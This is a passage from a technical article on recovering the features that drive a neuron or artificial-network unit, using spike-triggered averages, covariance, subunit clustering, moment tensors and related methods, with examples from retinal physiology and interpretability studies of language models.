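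The proof assumes that the inputs are random vectors of ±1, the response is a polynomial of a fixed number of filter outputs, and the similarity measure depends only on the dot product of two inputs. It also assumes that the relevant subspace is not concentrated on a few input components, and that the part of the polynomial with degree at most p depends on every relevant direction. Under these assumptions, the method recovers the subspace from D^(p+δ) samples, where D is the input dimension and δ is between 0 and 1. Accurate prediction requires about D^(p*) samples, where p* is the full degree of the polynomial.

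One of Zhu and colleagues' test functions is z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24, where z is the output of a single filter. The filter can be found from the linear term, so p = 1, but half of the variance comes from the fourth-degree term. In 100 dimensions, the theory predicts that finding the filter should take somewhere between 100 and 10,000 samples, whereas accurate prediction would take about 100 million. In the experiments, the angle between the estimated and true filters became small while the prediction error was still relatively large. They then used G to stretch the inputs along the relevant directions and fitted the model again. Repeating this improved both the estimated subspace and the predictions. They also ran tests with Gaussian inputs and with filters confined to a few components, and conclude that the method works in more cases than their proof covers.

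This is less helpful to someone who can generate white noise. A polynomial's terms of degree at most two have the gradient a + Mx, so their gradient outer product under white noise is aaᵀ + M², which contains the same directions as a and M together. For p = 2, the theorem covers only sample sizes above D², while a direct estimate of M needs a number of samples proportional to D. For z₁z₂z₃, p is 3, so in 784 dimensions the theorem covers only sample sizes above 482 million, although three gradients of the unit itself would be enough.

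### When to sample activations instead

A ReLU unit has a zero gradient whenever it is off, so an investigator using its gradient still needs random inputs to find one that turns it on. With one filter and a threshold of four standard deviations, this takes about 32,000 noise inputs on average. The gradient at that input gives the filter exactly, whereas an accurate activation-weighted average would take millions of inputs. The investigator can avoid the search by differentiating the value just before the ReLU, which has a useful gradient at every input.

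Even with full access to the network, sampling activations can work better than averaging gradients if a unit has steep, fine-scale variation. For a unit that computes z₁ + 0.01 sin(10,000z₂), the mean of n gradients has an expected squared error of 5,000/n, almost all of it along the second filter. The activation-weighted average has an expected squared error of about 785/n, spread over all 784 dimensions. Smoothing the gradients also removes the problem, because noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1 averages the sine term to practically nothing.

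When both activations and gradients are available, comparing them can reveal jumps in the unit's response. If the inputs are white noise of unit variance and the activation-weighted average differs from the mean gradient by more than sampling error, the gradients do not capture part of the response, and the investigator should rely on the activations.

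## Separating a recovered subspace into individual features

The relevant subspace determines which changes to the input can affect a unit, but it does not identify individual features, because many sets of filters span the same subspace. Schwartz and colleagues point out that applying any invertible linear transformation to the filters, and changing the response curve to match, gives a model with identical responses.

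Choosing one set of filters requires an assumption about how their outputs combine. The usual assumption is that the response is a sum of J components, each with one filter and its own response curve:

f(x) = g₁(w₁·x) + … + g_J(w_J·x).

Physiologists call these components subunits.

### Two filters 60 degrees apart

Take the unit max(0, w₁·x) + max(0, w₂·x), where both filters have length 1 and the angle between them is 60 degrees, so w₁·w₂ = 0.5. Under white noise of unit variance, the activation-weighted average is 0.5(w₁ + w₂) and the second-moment matrix is M = 0.40(w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ). Multiplying M by the sum and the difference of the filters gives

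M(w₁ + w₂) = 0.60(w₁ + w₂) and M(w₁ − w₂) = 0.20(w₁ − w₂).

The unit eigenvectors are therefore e₊ = (w₁ + w₂)/√3 and e₋ = w₁ − w₂. The vector e₊ lies 30 degrees from both filters, and e₋ lies 60 degrees from w₁ and 120 degrees from w₂, so neither eigenvector matches either filter. More samples do not fix this, because M is symmetric and its eigenvectors for different eigenvalues are perpendicular whatever the angle between the filters.

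The gradient outer product has the same two eigenvectors, but the individual gradients contain the answer:

| Filters with positive output | Share of noise inputs | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/3 | 0 |
| w₁ only | 1/6 | w₁ |
| w₂ only | 1/6 | w₂ |
| both | 1/3 | w₁ + w₂ |

Anyone with access to this unit's gradient can list its distinct values. This is less practical for a deep unit, whose gradient can take a huge number of values depending on which hidden units are on.

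Some units have no uniquely correct set of filters. The response (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)² equals 1.5(e₊·x)² + 0.5(e₋·x)² for every input, so no experiment on the unit can distinguish the two pairs of filters. The same is true of any output of a bilinear layer. When the eigenvalues are equal, as for z₁² + z₂², even the choice of perpendicular pair is arbitrary.

In *A Low-Rank Method for Characterizing High-Level Neural Computations*, Kaardal, Theunissen and Sharpee (2017) used a quadratic model for auditory neurons in songbirds. Limiting the quadratic part to r directions reduced its free parameters from about D²/2 to rD, but its eigenvectors are still only a perpendicular basis. Kaardal and colleagues also described how the components combine, as a logical OR (any one component is enough) or AND (the neuron needs them together). A sum of rectified filters resembles OR, but a neuron that computes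 AND may not fit the assumption that components sum.

### More components than dimensions

A plane can contain any number of filters. Suppose a unit adds three ReLUs whose filters lie in one plane, 120 degrees apart. The filters sum to zero, so the average is zero. Both nonzero eigenvalues of M are 0.60. The unit 0.30(z₁² + z₂²) has the same average and M, even though it has no preferred directions in the plane.

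This matters for polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated features, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The number of features can differ from the dimension K of the relevant subspace. If each feature has a single filter, there are at least K features and possibly more. But there can be fewer than K if a single feature takes up several dimensions, as when a unit responds to one template at many positions.

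High thresholds make the components easier to separate. In the 60-degree example, half of the inputs that activate the unit turn on both ReLUs. If each ReLU had a threshold of 2, only about 10% of the active inputs would turn on both, and the rest would fall into two groups, one for each ReLU. Adding noise to real inputs can also help. If noise around a picture of a cat affects only the cat component, the activation-weighted average of that noise points along the cat filter.

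### Clustering the inputs that excite a unit

Shah, Brackbill and colleagues (2020), in *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering*, look for such groups directly. They assume that each component is an exponential, vⱼ exp(kⱼ·x), with a positive weight vⱼ. Multiplying the density of unit-variance white noise by exp(kⱼ·x) gives a density of the same shape centred on kⱼ. The assumption therefore means that the stimuli before spikes form overlapping round clouds, one centred on each filter. For an artificial unit with non-negative activations, the activation can replace the spike count:

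1. Choose the number of components, and start with random filters and weights.
2. Divide the activation of each input among the components in proportion to vⱼ exp(kⱼ·x).
3. Replace each filter with the mean of the inputs, weighted by the activation assigned to that component.
4. Adjust each weight so that the component's expected output matches its share of the activation, and return to step 2.

This method gives the spike-triggered average when there is one component and splits that average into parts when there are several. Most of the fits by Shah and colleagues converged in about 100 rounds, although the result may be only a local optimum.

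The method was applied to OFF parasol cells, a type of ganglion cell in the macaque retina that responds to darkening. Four to six components typically gave the best predictions on new data. A test of the components used noise frames from which the part along the cell's average filter had been removed. A one-filter model predicts no response to these frames, but the cells responded reliably. The correlation between that model's predictions and the recorded firing rates averaged 0.02, 0.12 and 0.03 in three retinas. Predictions improved as components were added and levelled off at about four to six.

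This is strong evidence against a single filter, but the number of components does not give the number of parts in the retina. The recovered components were larger and fewer than the bipolar cells that probably supply the ganglion cells' input. In a simulation with 12 bipolar cells and similarly coarse pixels, each component combined several bipolar cells. Finer pixels did not fix this, because they require more data and excite cells less. With 97 minutes of fine-grained noise, one of five components resembled the whole average and the other four were mostly noise. A penalty that favoured groups of neighbouring pixels made the components compact again. Krueppel (2024) instead changed the stimulus, using ideas from tomography and super-resolution microscopy to excite ganglion cells efficiently while keeping fine spatial detail. This method identified the layout of subunits in the primate retina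 with little recording time.

If a response is exactly a sum of exponentials, its filters and weights are unique, because exponentials with different filters are linearly independent. The guarantee disappears if another unknown curve follows the sum. For example,

(exp(k₁·x) + exp(k₂·x))² = exp(2k₁·x) + 2exp((k₁ + k₂)·x) + exp(2k₂·x).

The same response can be modeled as two components whose sum is squared, or as three components that are simply added, one of which is a blend of the other two. Shah and colleagues allow for a nonlinearity after the sum, but they estimate it only after clustering.

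The method can still be useful when the components are not exponential. For the 60-degree ReLU unit, with unlimited samples, it would converge to two filters about 50 degrees apart, each about 5 degrees from a true filter, which is much closer than the eigenvectors are.

### Non-negative factorisation

Another approach restricts the filters instead of the response curves. Liu, Schreyer and colleagues (2017), in *Inference of neuronal functional circuitry with spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorization*, assume that no filter has negative weights. In outline, the algorithm has four steps:

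1. Arrange the stimuli that preceded spikes as the columns of a matrix.
2. Approximate this matrix as the product of a matrix of non-negative filters and a matrix showing how much of each filter every stimulus contains.
3. Improve the two matrices in turn, holding the other fixed, with a penalty that pushes small filter weights to zero.
4. Keep the filters that form compact patches and discard those that look like noise.

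Suppose the real filters for a four-pixel input are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Their difference, (1, 1, −1, −1), is an eigenvector of M, but the restriction to non-negative weights excludes it. The restriction still allows the blend (2, 2, 1, 1), so the method also needs the penalty, which favours filters with many zeros. In general, the real filters are the sparsest non-negative choice if each has a non-zero weight on at least one pixel where all the others have zero. Otherwise, the method can return the wrong filters. For example, if the real filters are (2, 1) and (1, 2), it can return (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, because they span the same plane and are sparser.

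Liu and colleagues recorded bipolar and ganglion cells simultaneously in salamander retinas and found that their results matched the bipolar cells well. Few other methods have been tested so directly. Shah and colleagues later applied factorisation and clustering to a simulated cell with five subunits. Factorisation often returned mixtures of subunits, and its results varied more between random starting points than those of clustering. However, Shah and colleagues used no sparsity penalty and omitted a step that Liu and colleagues recommend, so the comparison does not show factorisation at its best.

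Filters in artificial networks usually have both positive and negative weights, as an edge detector must, so non-negative factorisation is unsuitable for most image units. It may suit a unit that takes its inputs from a ReLU layer and has only positive weights.

### Fitting a sum of rectified filters

A more flexible method is to fit the whole model f(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ). The investigator projects the inputs onto the recovered subspace, chooses a number of components, and adjusts the parameters by gradient descent to reduce the prediction error. Repeating the fit from several random starts helps to avoid poor local optima, and testing it on new inputs helps to choose the number of components. The projection makes fitting much easier by reducing the number of free weights in each filter, for example from 784 to two when the inputs are 784-pixel images and the subspace is two-dimensional.

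Subunit models of neurons are often cumbersome to fit, according to *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, so researchers add assumptions. In *Mapping nonlinear receptive field structure in primate retina at single cone resolution*, Freeman, Field and colleagues (2015) assumed that each cone, a light-sensitive cell, feeds only one subunit. Shah and colleagues consider this effective for subunits with one or two cones but probably wrong for parasol cells. In their own tests, a model that reused one 4-by-4-pixel filter at every position predicted a ganglion cell's responses better than a model with separate filters when data were scarce, but worse when there were more data.

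A model can predict a unit's responses well and still have the wrong components. For the 60-degree unit, the best sum of one curve along e₊ and another along e₋ explains 98.7% of the variance, although both directions are wrong. Spiking noise could easily hide the remaining 1.3% in a neuron, but the error would be visible in an artificial unit.

The response of a ReLU sum also has a kink wherever wⱼ·x + bⱼ = 0, and the gradient changes by vⱼwⱼ across it. If no two components share a kink, these changes determine each filter's direction up to sign, even when there are more filters than dimensions. The sign cannot always be recovered, because max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z). In the 120-degree example, reversing all three filters leaves the response unchanged at every input because the extra linear terms cancel. For deeper units, the kinks bend where earlier hidden units switch on or off, so one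 kink no longer corresponds to one filter.

### Moment tensors

Higher moments can separate components without a search. M has the form Σⱼ cⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ, which other sets of filters can reproduce. A third-order tensor is an array of numbers with three indices. For a sum of components, averaging the response times the third-degree Hermite terms gives a tensor T with entries

Tₐᵦᵧ = Σⱼ dⱼwⱼₐwⱼᵦwⱼᵧ,

where dⱼ is the mean third derivative of component j's response curve. If the filters are linearly independent and no dⱼ is zero, only one set of filter directions produces this tensor. The algorithm is as follows:

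1. Project the inputs onto the recovered subspace and estimate T there.
2. Take two random weighted sums of T's slices, which are the matrices obtained by fixing one index. This gives two K-by-K matrices, A and B.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of AB⁻¹.

Both A and B have the form Σⱼ(coefficient)wⱼwⱼᵀ, with different coefficients. The eigenvectors of AB⁻¹ are the filters wⱼ, and these eigenvectors need not be perpendicular because AB⁻¹ is generally not symmetric.

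The right tensor order depends on the response curve. For max(0, w·x − b), the third-order coefficient is b·p(b), where p is the standard normal density, so it is zero for a ReLU with no threshold (b = 0). The fourth-order coefficient, (b² − 1)p(b), is nonzero at b = 0 but zero at b = 1. With a fourth-order tensor, fixing two indices instead of one gives the matrices for step 2.

Someone probing a network can get the same information from two second-moment matrices measured with noise centred at different points, because moving the centre changes the coefficients cⱼ but not the filters. For the 60-degree unit, let M₀ be the matrix for noise centred on zero and M₁ the matrix for noise centred on e₊ + e₋, both restricted to the plane. Then M₁M₀⁻¹ has eigenvalues 0.39 and 0.94, and its eigenvectors are w₁ and w₂. If the response is quadratic, M₁ equals M₀ and the method correctly gives no answer.

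This method finds at most K filters, but higher-order tensors can sometimes determine more. In ten dimensions, a fourth-order tensor has 715 independent entries, enough for about 70 components with ten free numbers each. In two dimensions, it has only five entries, too few for three components, which have six free numbers in total. For the 120-degree unit, the fourth-order tensor is the same in every direction, and the preferred directions first appear at order six. Estimates at such high orders are noisy, so fitting the components directly may be easier.

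### Looking at the hidden units

Even a correct set of components may not match the parts that produce the response. In the retina, researchers often attribute subunits to the connections between bipolar and ganglion cells. *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina* found subunit properties earlier in the circuit, in horizontal and bipolar cells, and traced them to nonlinearities in the cones.

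In an artificial network, an investigator can inspect the hidden units directly. Suppose one network implements the 120-degree unit with the filters w₁, w₂ and w₃, and another implements it with their negatives. The two networks give the same response to every input, so only their hidden units distinguish them. For the input x = w₁, the hidden units contribute 1, 0 and 0 to the response in the first network, and 0, 0.5 and 0.5 in the second.

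In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) developed CODEC, a method for studying such contributions. A simple measure of a hidden unit's contribution is its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. They mainly used integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path so that the contributions add up to the output. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input from a few active patterns, to find groups of hidden units, called modes, that contribute together.

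In a test on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with 50,000 ImageNet photographs, CODEC's modes reconstructed the contributions with an average R² of 0.85. Although the autoencoder never received class labels, its modes matched the classes better than modes from activations did, especially in intermediate layers. For the class "black widow", removing the 2% of channels that its two best-matching modes picked out greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that recognising the class depends on those channels.

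Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to three-layer network models of the retina, trained on the responses of 4 to 17 ganglion cells to natural scenes. Earlier work had found that units in the first two layers, which have eight channels each, correlate closely with recordings from retinal interneurons that were not used for training. The gradient of a model cell's response with respect to the stimulus changed with the combination of active modes, ranging from a spot with a contrasting surround to oriented or textured patterns. The 60-degree unit is a simpler example, since its gradient is w₁, w₂ or their sum, depending on which ReLUs are on. In the retina, physiologists can use the modes to form testable hypotheses about which interneurons drive a ganglion cell at a given moment.

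CODEC's reported modes use only positive contributions, so they leave out hidden units that suppress the output. The modes were also less stable in later layers when the number of modes was no larger than the number of channels. Each mode is a group of hidden units rather than a list of input features, so if one of its channels is polysemantic, the investigator still has to separate that channel's components.

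## Curved feature sets and units with memory

Some units are easy to describe in words but need many filters. This can happen when the inputs that excite a unit form a curved set, such as one pattern at many positions. It can also happen when earlier inputs change how the unit responds to the current one.

### One template at sixteen positions

Suppose a convolutional unit compares a 7-by-7 template with the 16 non-overlapping patches of a 28-by-28 image and outputs the largest of the 16 dot products. Let tᵢ be an image that contains the template at position i and zeros everywhere else, scaled to length 1. The unit computes

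f(x) = max(t₁·x, …, t₁₆·x).

The shifted templates do not overlap, so they are perpendicular and the relevant subspace has 16 dimensions. But only the position varies, and a row number and a column number specify it.

The unit's gradient is tᵢ whenever position i gives the largest output. Under white noise of unit variance, this happens for one input in 16, so the activation-weighted average is

a = (t₁ + … + t₁₆)/16.

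This vector has length 0.25, and its cosine with each shifted template is also 0.25. A picture of it shows 16 faint copies of the template side by side. In most convolutional layers, the positions overlap, so the copies would blur together. If the template is a striped pattern whose weights sum to zero, copies shifted one pixel at a time cancel almost everywhere except near the edges of the image.

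The best linear fit explains only 21% of the variance in this unit's activation. The second-moment matrix M has 15 equal eigenvalues of 0.12, and their eigenvectors, together with the average, span the relevant subspace. In 784 dimensions, these eigenvalues begin to stand out from sampling error at about 13,000 noise inputs, and the eigenvectors reach a cosine of 0.95 with the subspace at roughly 135,000. Because the eigenvalues are equal, each estimated eigenvector is an arbitrary mixture of shifted templates and may not resemble the template.

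Adding noise to an input that already excites the unit works much better. If the starting input is 3t₁, position 1 gives the largest output for about 87% of the noise samples, and the average of the noise has a cosine above 0.99 with t₁. Repeating this with starting images that contain the pattern at other positions gives the same template at those positions. The investigator can then describe the unit with one template and a list of positions instead of 16 separate filters.

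### Recomputing the average within slices

Another way to study a curved feature set is to find one filter, group the inputs by that filter's output, and compute a new average in each group. The previous use of slicing grouped inputs by the unit's activation. For an artificial unit, slicing by filter output has four steps:

1. Compute the average a from white-noise inputs.
2. Sort the inputs by a·x and divide them into slices of equal size.
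3. In each slice, subtract the mean activation, multiply each remaining activation by the part of its input perpendicular to a, and average the products.
4. Put the slice averages in a matrix and use a singular value decomposition to count the independent directions.

With Gaussian white noise, the part of the input perpendicular to a is independent of a·x, so Stein's lemma still applies to that part within each slice. Each slice average is therefore the mean gradient in that slice with the component along a removed. If a is accurate, every slice average lies in the relevant subspace, apart from sampling error.

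For the unit z₁ + (z₁² − 1)z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the outputs of two perpendicular filters u₁ and u₂ of length 1, the average is u₁ and M is zero, so neither reveals u₂. With eight slices, the slice average is about 1.9u₂ in the two outermost slices and −0.97u₂ in the two innermost. These contributions cancel in the overall average but are visible in the separate slices.

The method fails for the unit with 16 template positions. That unit responds equally to the template at every position, and its average is also the same at every position, so no slice can favour one position over another. Every slice average is zero apart from sampling error. An investigator also cannot slice by the average if it is zero, but could slice by an eigenvector of M instead.

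### The Hodgkin–Huxley neuron

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used slice-wise averaging on the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations from 1952 that describes how currents through a nerve cell's membrane produce spikes. They drove the model with a randomly varying current and represented its recent history as 200 numbers. Because one spike affects the next, they analysed only isolated spikes, meaning those that came after at least 60 milliseconds without a spike.

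The covariance analysis identified two directions related to the spikes. One closely resembled the average, and the other was close to its time derivative. A neuron that spikes whenever one filter's output crosses a threshold would also give a filter and its derivative, but the stimuli before its spikes would vary less than usual along both directions, because the filter output must be at the threshold and rising. In the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the stimuli before spikes varied more than usual along the derivative and formed a curved band in the plane of the two directions, a pattern that a single threshold on one filter could not produce.

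Agüera y Arcas and colleagues judged the two-dimensional description by measuring how much information it captured about the timing of a spike. The model has no randomness, so the full current history determines each spike time exactly. The total information therefore depends on the width of the time bins, and halving that width adds one bit.

The average alone captured at most about 3.2 bits per spike, and the two linear dimensions captured at most about 4.1. The two-dimensional description captured the largest share of the total information, 75%, with 3-millisecond bins. With finer bins, the total kept rising but the captured information levelled off. This loss could matter in real neurons, whose spike times are often reproducible to within 1 or 2 milliseconds.

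Agüera y Arcas and colleagues divided the spikes into slices instead of adding more directions from the covariance analysis. They sorted 80,000 isolated spikes by the projection of the preceding current onto the overall average, then split them into eight slices of 10,000. The averages in these slices contained at least four independent directions in addition to the overall average. But within any one slice, the description still uses only two numbers, the projections onto the overall average and onto that slice's own direction. Because the slice's direction changes from one slice to the next, the description is a curved two-dimensional surface in a space of at least five dimensions.

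The curved description captured up to 4.8 bits of information, or about 90% of the total at a resolution of roughly 1 millisecond. The slices also revealed at least five directions in all, whereas a covariance analysis of a similar number of spikes could resolve only two spike-related directions.

These percentages apply to one model neuron under one kind of noise. In an earlier simulation with different noise, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that two linear dimensions captured nearly 70% of the information at best, using 5.5-millisecond bins. But the comparison between the linear and curved descriptions used the same model neuron and noise for both, so it is good evidence that the curvature matters.

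In *Single neuron computation*, Hong, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall showed how such curvature can arise in a simpler model with two variables, the voltage and a slower recovery variable, which filter the incoming current differently. They first replaced the model's dynamics with a linear approximation and added a threshold. A straight threshold in the plane of the two variables gave two significant directions, both with reduced variance. A bent or curved threshold gave three directions and could increase the variance along one of them. The full nonlinear model had additional, weaker directions because its variables also respond to products of past currents.

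### Curved features in language models

Researchers have found that, in language models, the activations that represent a variable such as the day of the week can move along a curve as the variable changes. This curve is in a layer's activations rather than in the set of inputs that excite a unit, but it affects what researchers can learn from random noise in that layer.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters on the current line. They computed the mean activation for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 means traced a twisting curve, and six directions contained 95% of their variance, although only the count changed. When they replaced an activation's components along these directions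 with those for another count, the model's line-break predictions changed accordingly.

A linear regression on the activations still predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. A good linear fit is therefore weak evidence that a feature lies along a single direction.

Gurnee and colleagues also found ten learned features that divide the curve between them. One is active at counts of about 35 to 55. It applies a threshold to a single dot product with the activations, so it has only one filter even though it responds to a range in the middle of the scale. Averaging Gaussian noise in that layer should recover the filter, but it would not reveal the range of counts, which depends on where the curve bends towards the filter. The investigator would need real text to find the range.

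Most samples of Gaussian noise also land away from the curve. If activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance lands within 0.1 of the circle only about 15% of the time.

The best-known circles represent weekdays and months. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found them in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They define a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift separates it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A circle meets this definition because each coordinate restricts the values the other can take.

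Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use these circles. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and moved the activation for the starting day to another point on the circle. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer's activations. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" shifted the activation towards the next day, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously.

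More recent experiments cast doubt on that suggestion. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that explicit times of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as the times of day did. Moving an activation halfway towards the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

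Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the circle in an early layer. The model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. They conclude that the circle behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous ring, although part of the pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names. Moving activations in a late layer gave smoother changes, which could explain why earlier work found a continuous ring.

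Weekdays are separate categories, so other variables may behave differently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that output changes smoothly along curves for variables such as colour and temperature. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that the best directions for reading a distribution's mean from a model's activations rotate as the mean changes, much as the slice averages do in the Hodgkin–Huxley model.

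An investigator can study a unit that reads from such a curve by adding small amounts of noise to real activations at several values of the variable and comparing the averages. The noisy inputs stay near the curve, and the investigator does not have to assume that points between real activations are meaningful.

### A neuron that resets

Memory can make a linear description fail even when the rule behind a response is simple. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall showed this with the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. In this model, incoming current charges the cell while the charge leaks away. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the cell spikes and the voltage returns to zero.

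Between spikes, the voltage is a weighted sum of past currents. The weights decay exponentially, with a time constant of 10 milliseconds in the simulation. The neuron therefore appears to apply one known filter and then a threshold, which is the case that reverse correlation should handle best.

The average did not recover the filter, since it was not exponential and its tail decayed at the wrong rate. Current from before the last spike no longer affects the voltage, so the effective filter covers only the time since that spike. If the last spike was 5 milliseconds ago, for example, the filter covers only those 5 milliseconds. The average mixes these shortened filters according to how often each interval between spikes occurs.

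The covariance analysis failed in a different way. With Gaussian noise and a fixed number of filters, it should give a fixed number of nonzero eigenvalues, but the number of significant eigenvalues kept growing with the number of spikes. None of the eigenvectors matched the exponential filter. More data could not solve the problem because the shortened filters span the whole space of current histories. A K-filter model would need as many dimensions as there are time steps.

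The reset is another reason a neuron with fixed properties can appear to adapt to the strength of the noise. Stronger noise changes the intervals between spikes, which changes the mixture of shortened filters in the average.

### Isolated spikes

Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall corrected the analysis by using only spikes that followed at least 75 milliseconds of silence. They chose this period from the distribution of intervals between spikes. Beyond a certain length, the frequency of intervals fell exponentially, which indicates that the previous spike no longer affected the timing of the next one.

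Restricting the analysis to isolated spikes introduced another bias. A long silence excludes any current that would have caused a spike, so the remaining currents are no longer Gaussian white noise. Their mean is slightly negative, and their covariance also differs. Even with the restriction, the spike-triggered average did not match the filter, and the covariance analysis still gave a long series of significant eigenvectors.

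To separate the effects of the spike from those of the silence, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall examined each eigenvector between 65 and 45 milliseconds before the spike. That far back, the exponential filter has fallen to about 1% of its peak, so a direction related to the spike should be close to zero. Eigenvectors related to the silence look like waves that continue through this period. Exactly two eigenvectors were close to zero in this period, and one of them was the exponential filter.

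The other came from the definition of a spike. The voltage must cross the threshold from below, so the current at that moment must be large enough to outweigh the leak. The voltage must also not have crossed the threshold shortly before. These requirements restrict the current in the last few milliseconds and reduce its variance along a second direction. This direction results from recording only the moment of crossing and is not another feature that the neuron detects.

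An investigator could easily mistake the eigenvectors related to the silence for features that suppress the response, because they have negative eigenvalues and sharp structure close to the spike. The only sign of where they come from is that they continue far back into the silence.

Restricting the analysis to isolated spikes discards many of the recorded spikes, but the remaining data are easier to interpret, and the main effects appeared after about 10,000 spikes. This method explains only what triggers an isolated spike. A full model would also have to describe how spikes within a burst affect each other.

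Artificial spiking networks can have the same difficulty. *Training Spiking Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* (2017) computed spike-triggered averages for hidden neurons in a network trained on handwritten digits and found that averaging only the images that made a neuron spike first gave more selective features. The choice of spikes therefore affects the average, but this comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from interactions between spikes.

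### Recurrent units

Feed-forward units avoid these problems, but a recurrent unit depends on the network's state as well as on the current input. The state changes at every step according to

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where hₜ is the state and xₜ is the input at step t.

Reverse correlation can work on units with memory. If a unit computes hₜ = 0.8hₜ₋₁ + w·xₜ, its activation depends on a single filter over the whole input history, with weights w for the current input, 0.8w for the previous one, 0.64w for the one before, and so on. Reverse correlation recovers this filter if it averages complete input histories.

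The difficulty begins when the state changes the effect of later inputs. Suppose a unit normally computes v·xₜ, but an earlier input can reverse the sign of the output. If the reversal affects a random 10% of steps, independently of xₜ, the average over xₜ is 0.8v, which has the right direction but doesn't show that the sign ever changes. If the reversal affects half the steps instead, the average is zero.

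Lim (2020), in *Understanding Recurrent Neural Networks Using Nonequilibrium Response Theory*, derives a more general description for a class of noisy continuous-time networks. Lim writes the output as a series whose terms involve one past input, then products of two, and so on. Hong and colleagues show that the average for such a series combines the first term with contributions from the third and higher odd terms, and that these contributions depend on the noise variance.

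With an artificial network, the investigator can set the state directly instead of waiting for a period of silence. The investigator copies hₜ₋₁ from a run on real data, keeps it fixed, and feeds in many noise vectors as xₜ. The unit is then an ordinary function of xₜ, so the usual theorems apply. Repeating the experiment from other states shows how the unit's filter changes with the state. Because the investigator does not select inputs by their effect on the unit, setting the state directly avoids the bias that isolated spikes introduce. Recording the activation at every step, instead of only when it crosses a threshold, avoids the false second direction.

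Experiments on a trained network suggest that such changes can be fairly simple. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) studied a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network that classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. It used gradients instead of random noise to measure how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's sensitivity to its next input. Most words changed it little, but words such as "not" and "extremely" changed it a lot.

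The states after these modifying words lay close to a plane, and two directions accounted for 96.2% of their variance. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo modelled the change in sensitivity as a sum of fixed patterns, each multiplied by one projection of the state. One pattern explained 83% of the variation, two explained 96%, and three explained 98%. An investigator studying this network would therefore not need a separate filter for every possible history.

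A model that adds up a weight for each word classified 93.57% of reviews correctly, compared with 95.84% for the GRU. Including modifying words' effects, which fade over time, and adjustments for the beginning and end of a review raised the simpler model's accuracy to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap. Removing the modifier directions from the GRU's state at every step disrupted its handling of context but not its ability to add up positive and negative words.

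The same network also shows why waiting for memory to fade may not work. The effect of a modifying word on the state disappeared within about 5 to 10 steps, but the network stored its running total of positive and negative words as a position along a line of nearly stable states. Neutral inputs would barely change that total however long the investigator waited, so the investigator would have to set the state directly to give every noise input the same starting point.

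## Checking whether the recovered description is adequate

A set of filters and a response curve is adequate if it predicts the unit's activation on inputs that weren't used to find it. Whether a straight line fits the activations well, whether one filter with a suitable curve does, and whether the recovered filters span the whole relevant subspace are three separate questions.

### Linear fit, one-filter model and complete subspace

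For a unit that computes max(0, z), where z is the output of a unit-norm filter applied to white noise of unit variance, the best straight line in z explains 0.25 of the activation's variance of 0.341, or 73%. A quadratic term explains another 23%. But a one-filter model is exact, because its response curve can be the ReLU. The variance that the straight line leaves unexplained is therefore not evidence of a second filter.

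| Unit | Best linear fit | Best one-filter model | Filters in an exact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, z₁) | 73% | 100% | 1 |
| abs(z₁) | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂) | 73% | 85% | 2 |
| z₁ + 0.2z₂z₃ | 96% | 96% | 3 |

The last unit has the best linear fit in the table and needs the most filters.

The same distinction applies to language models. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) took six small models and replaced the feed-forward part of one layer at a time with a linear fit to its real activations. This raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by between 0.38% for one layer of GPT-2 Large and 513% for the first layer of Pythia-2.8B. But every hidden unit in these layers applies a fixed curve to one weighted sum of the layer's inputs, so each has exactly one filter in that input space, regardless of how much the linear replacement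 raises perplexity.

### Predicting activations on fresh noise

The simplest test uses new noise inputs. The investigator computes their filter outputs, reads the predicted activations off the response curve and compares them with the real ones. A convenient score is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the activation).

A perfect model scores 1.

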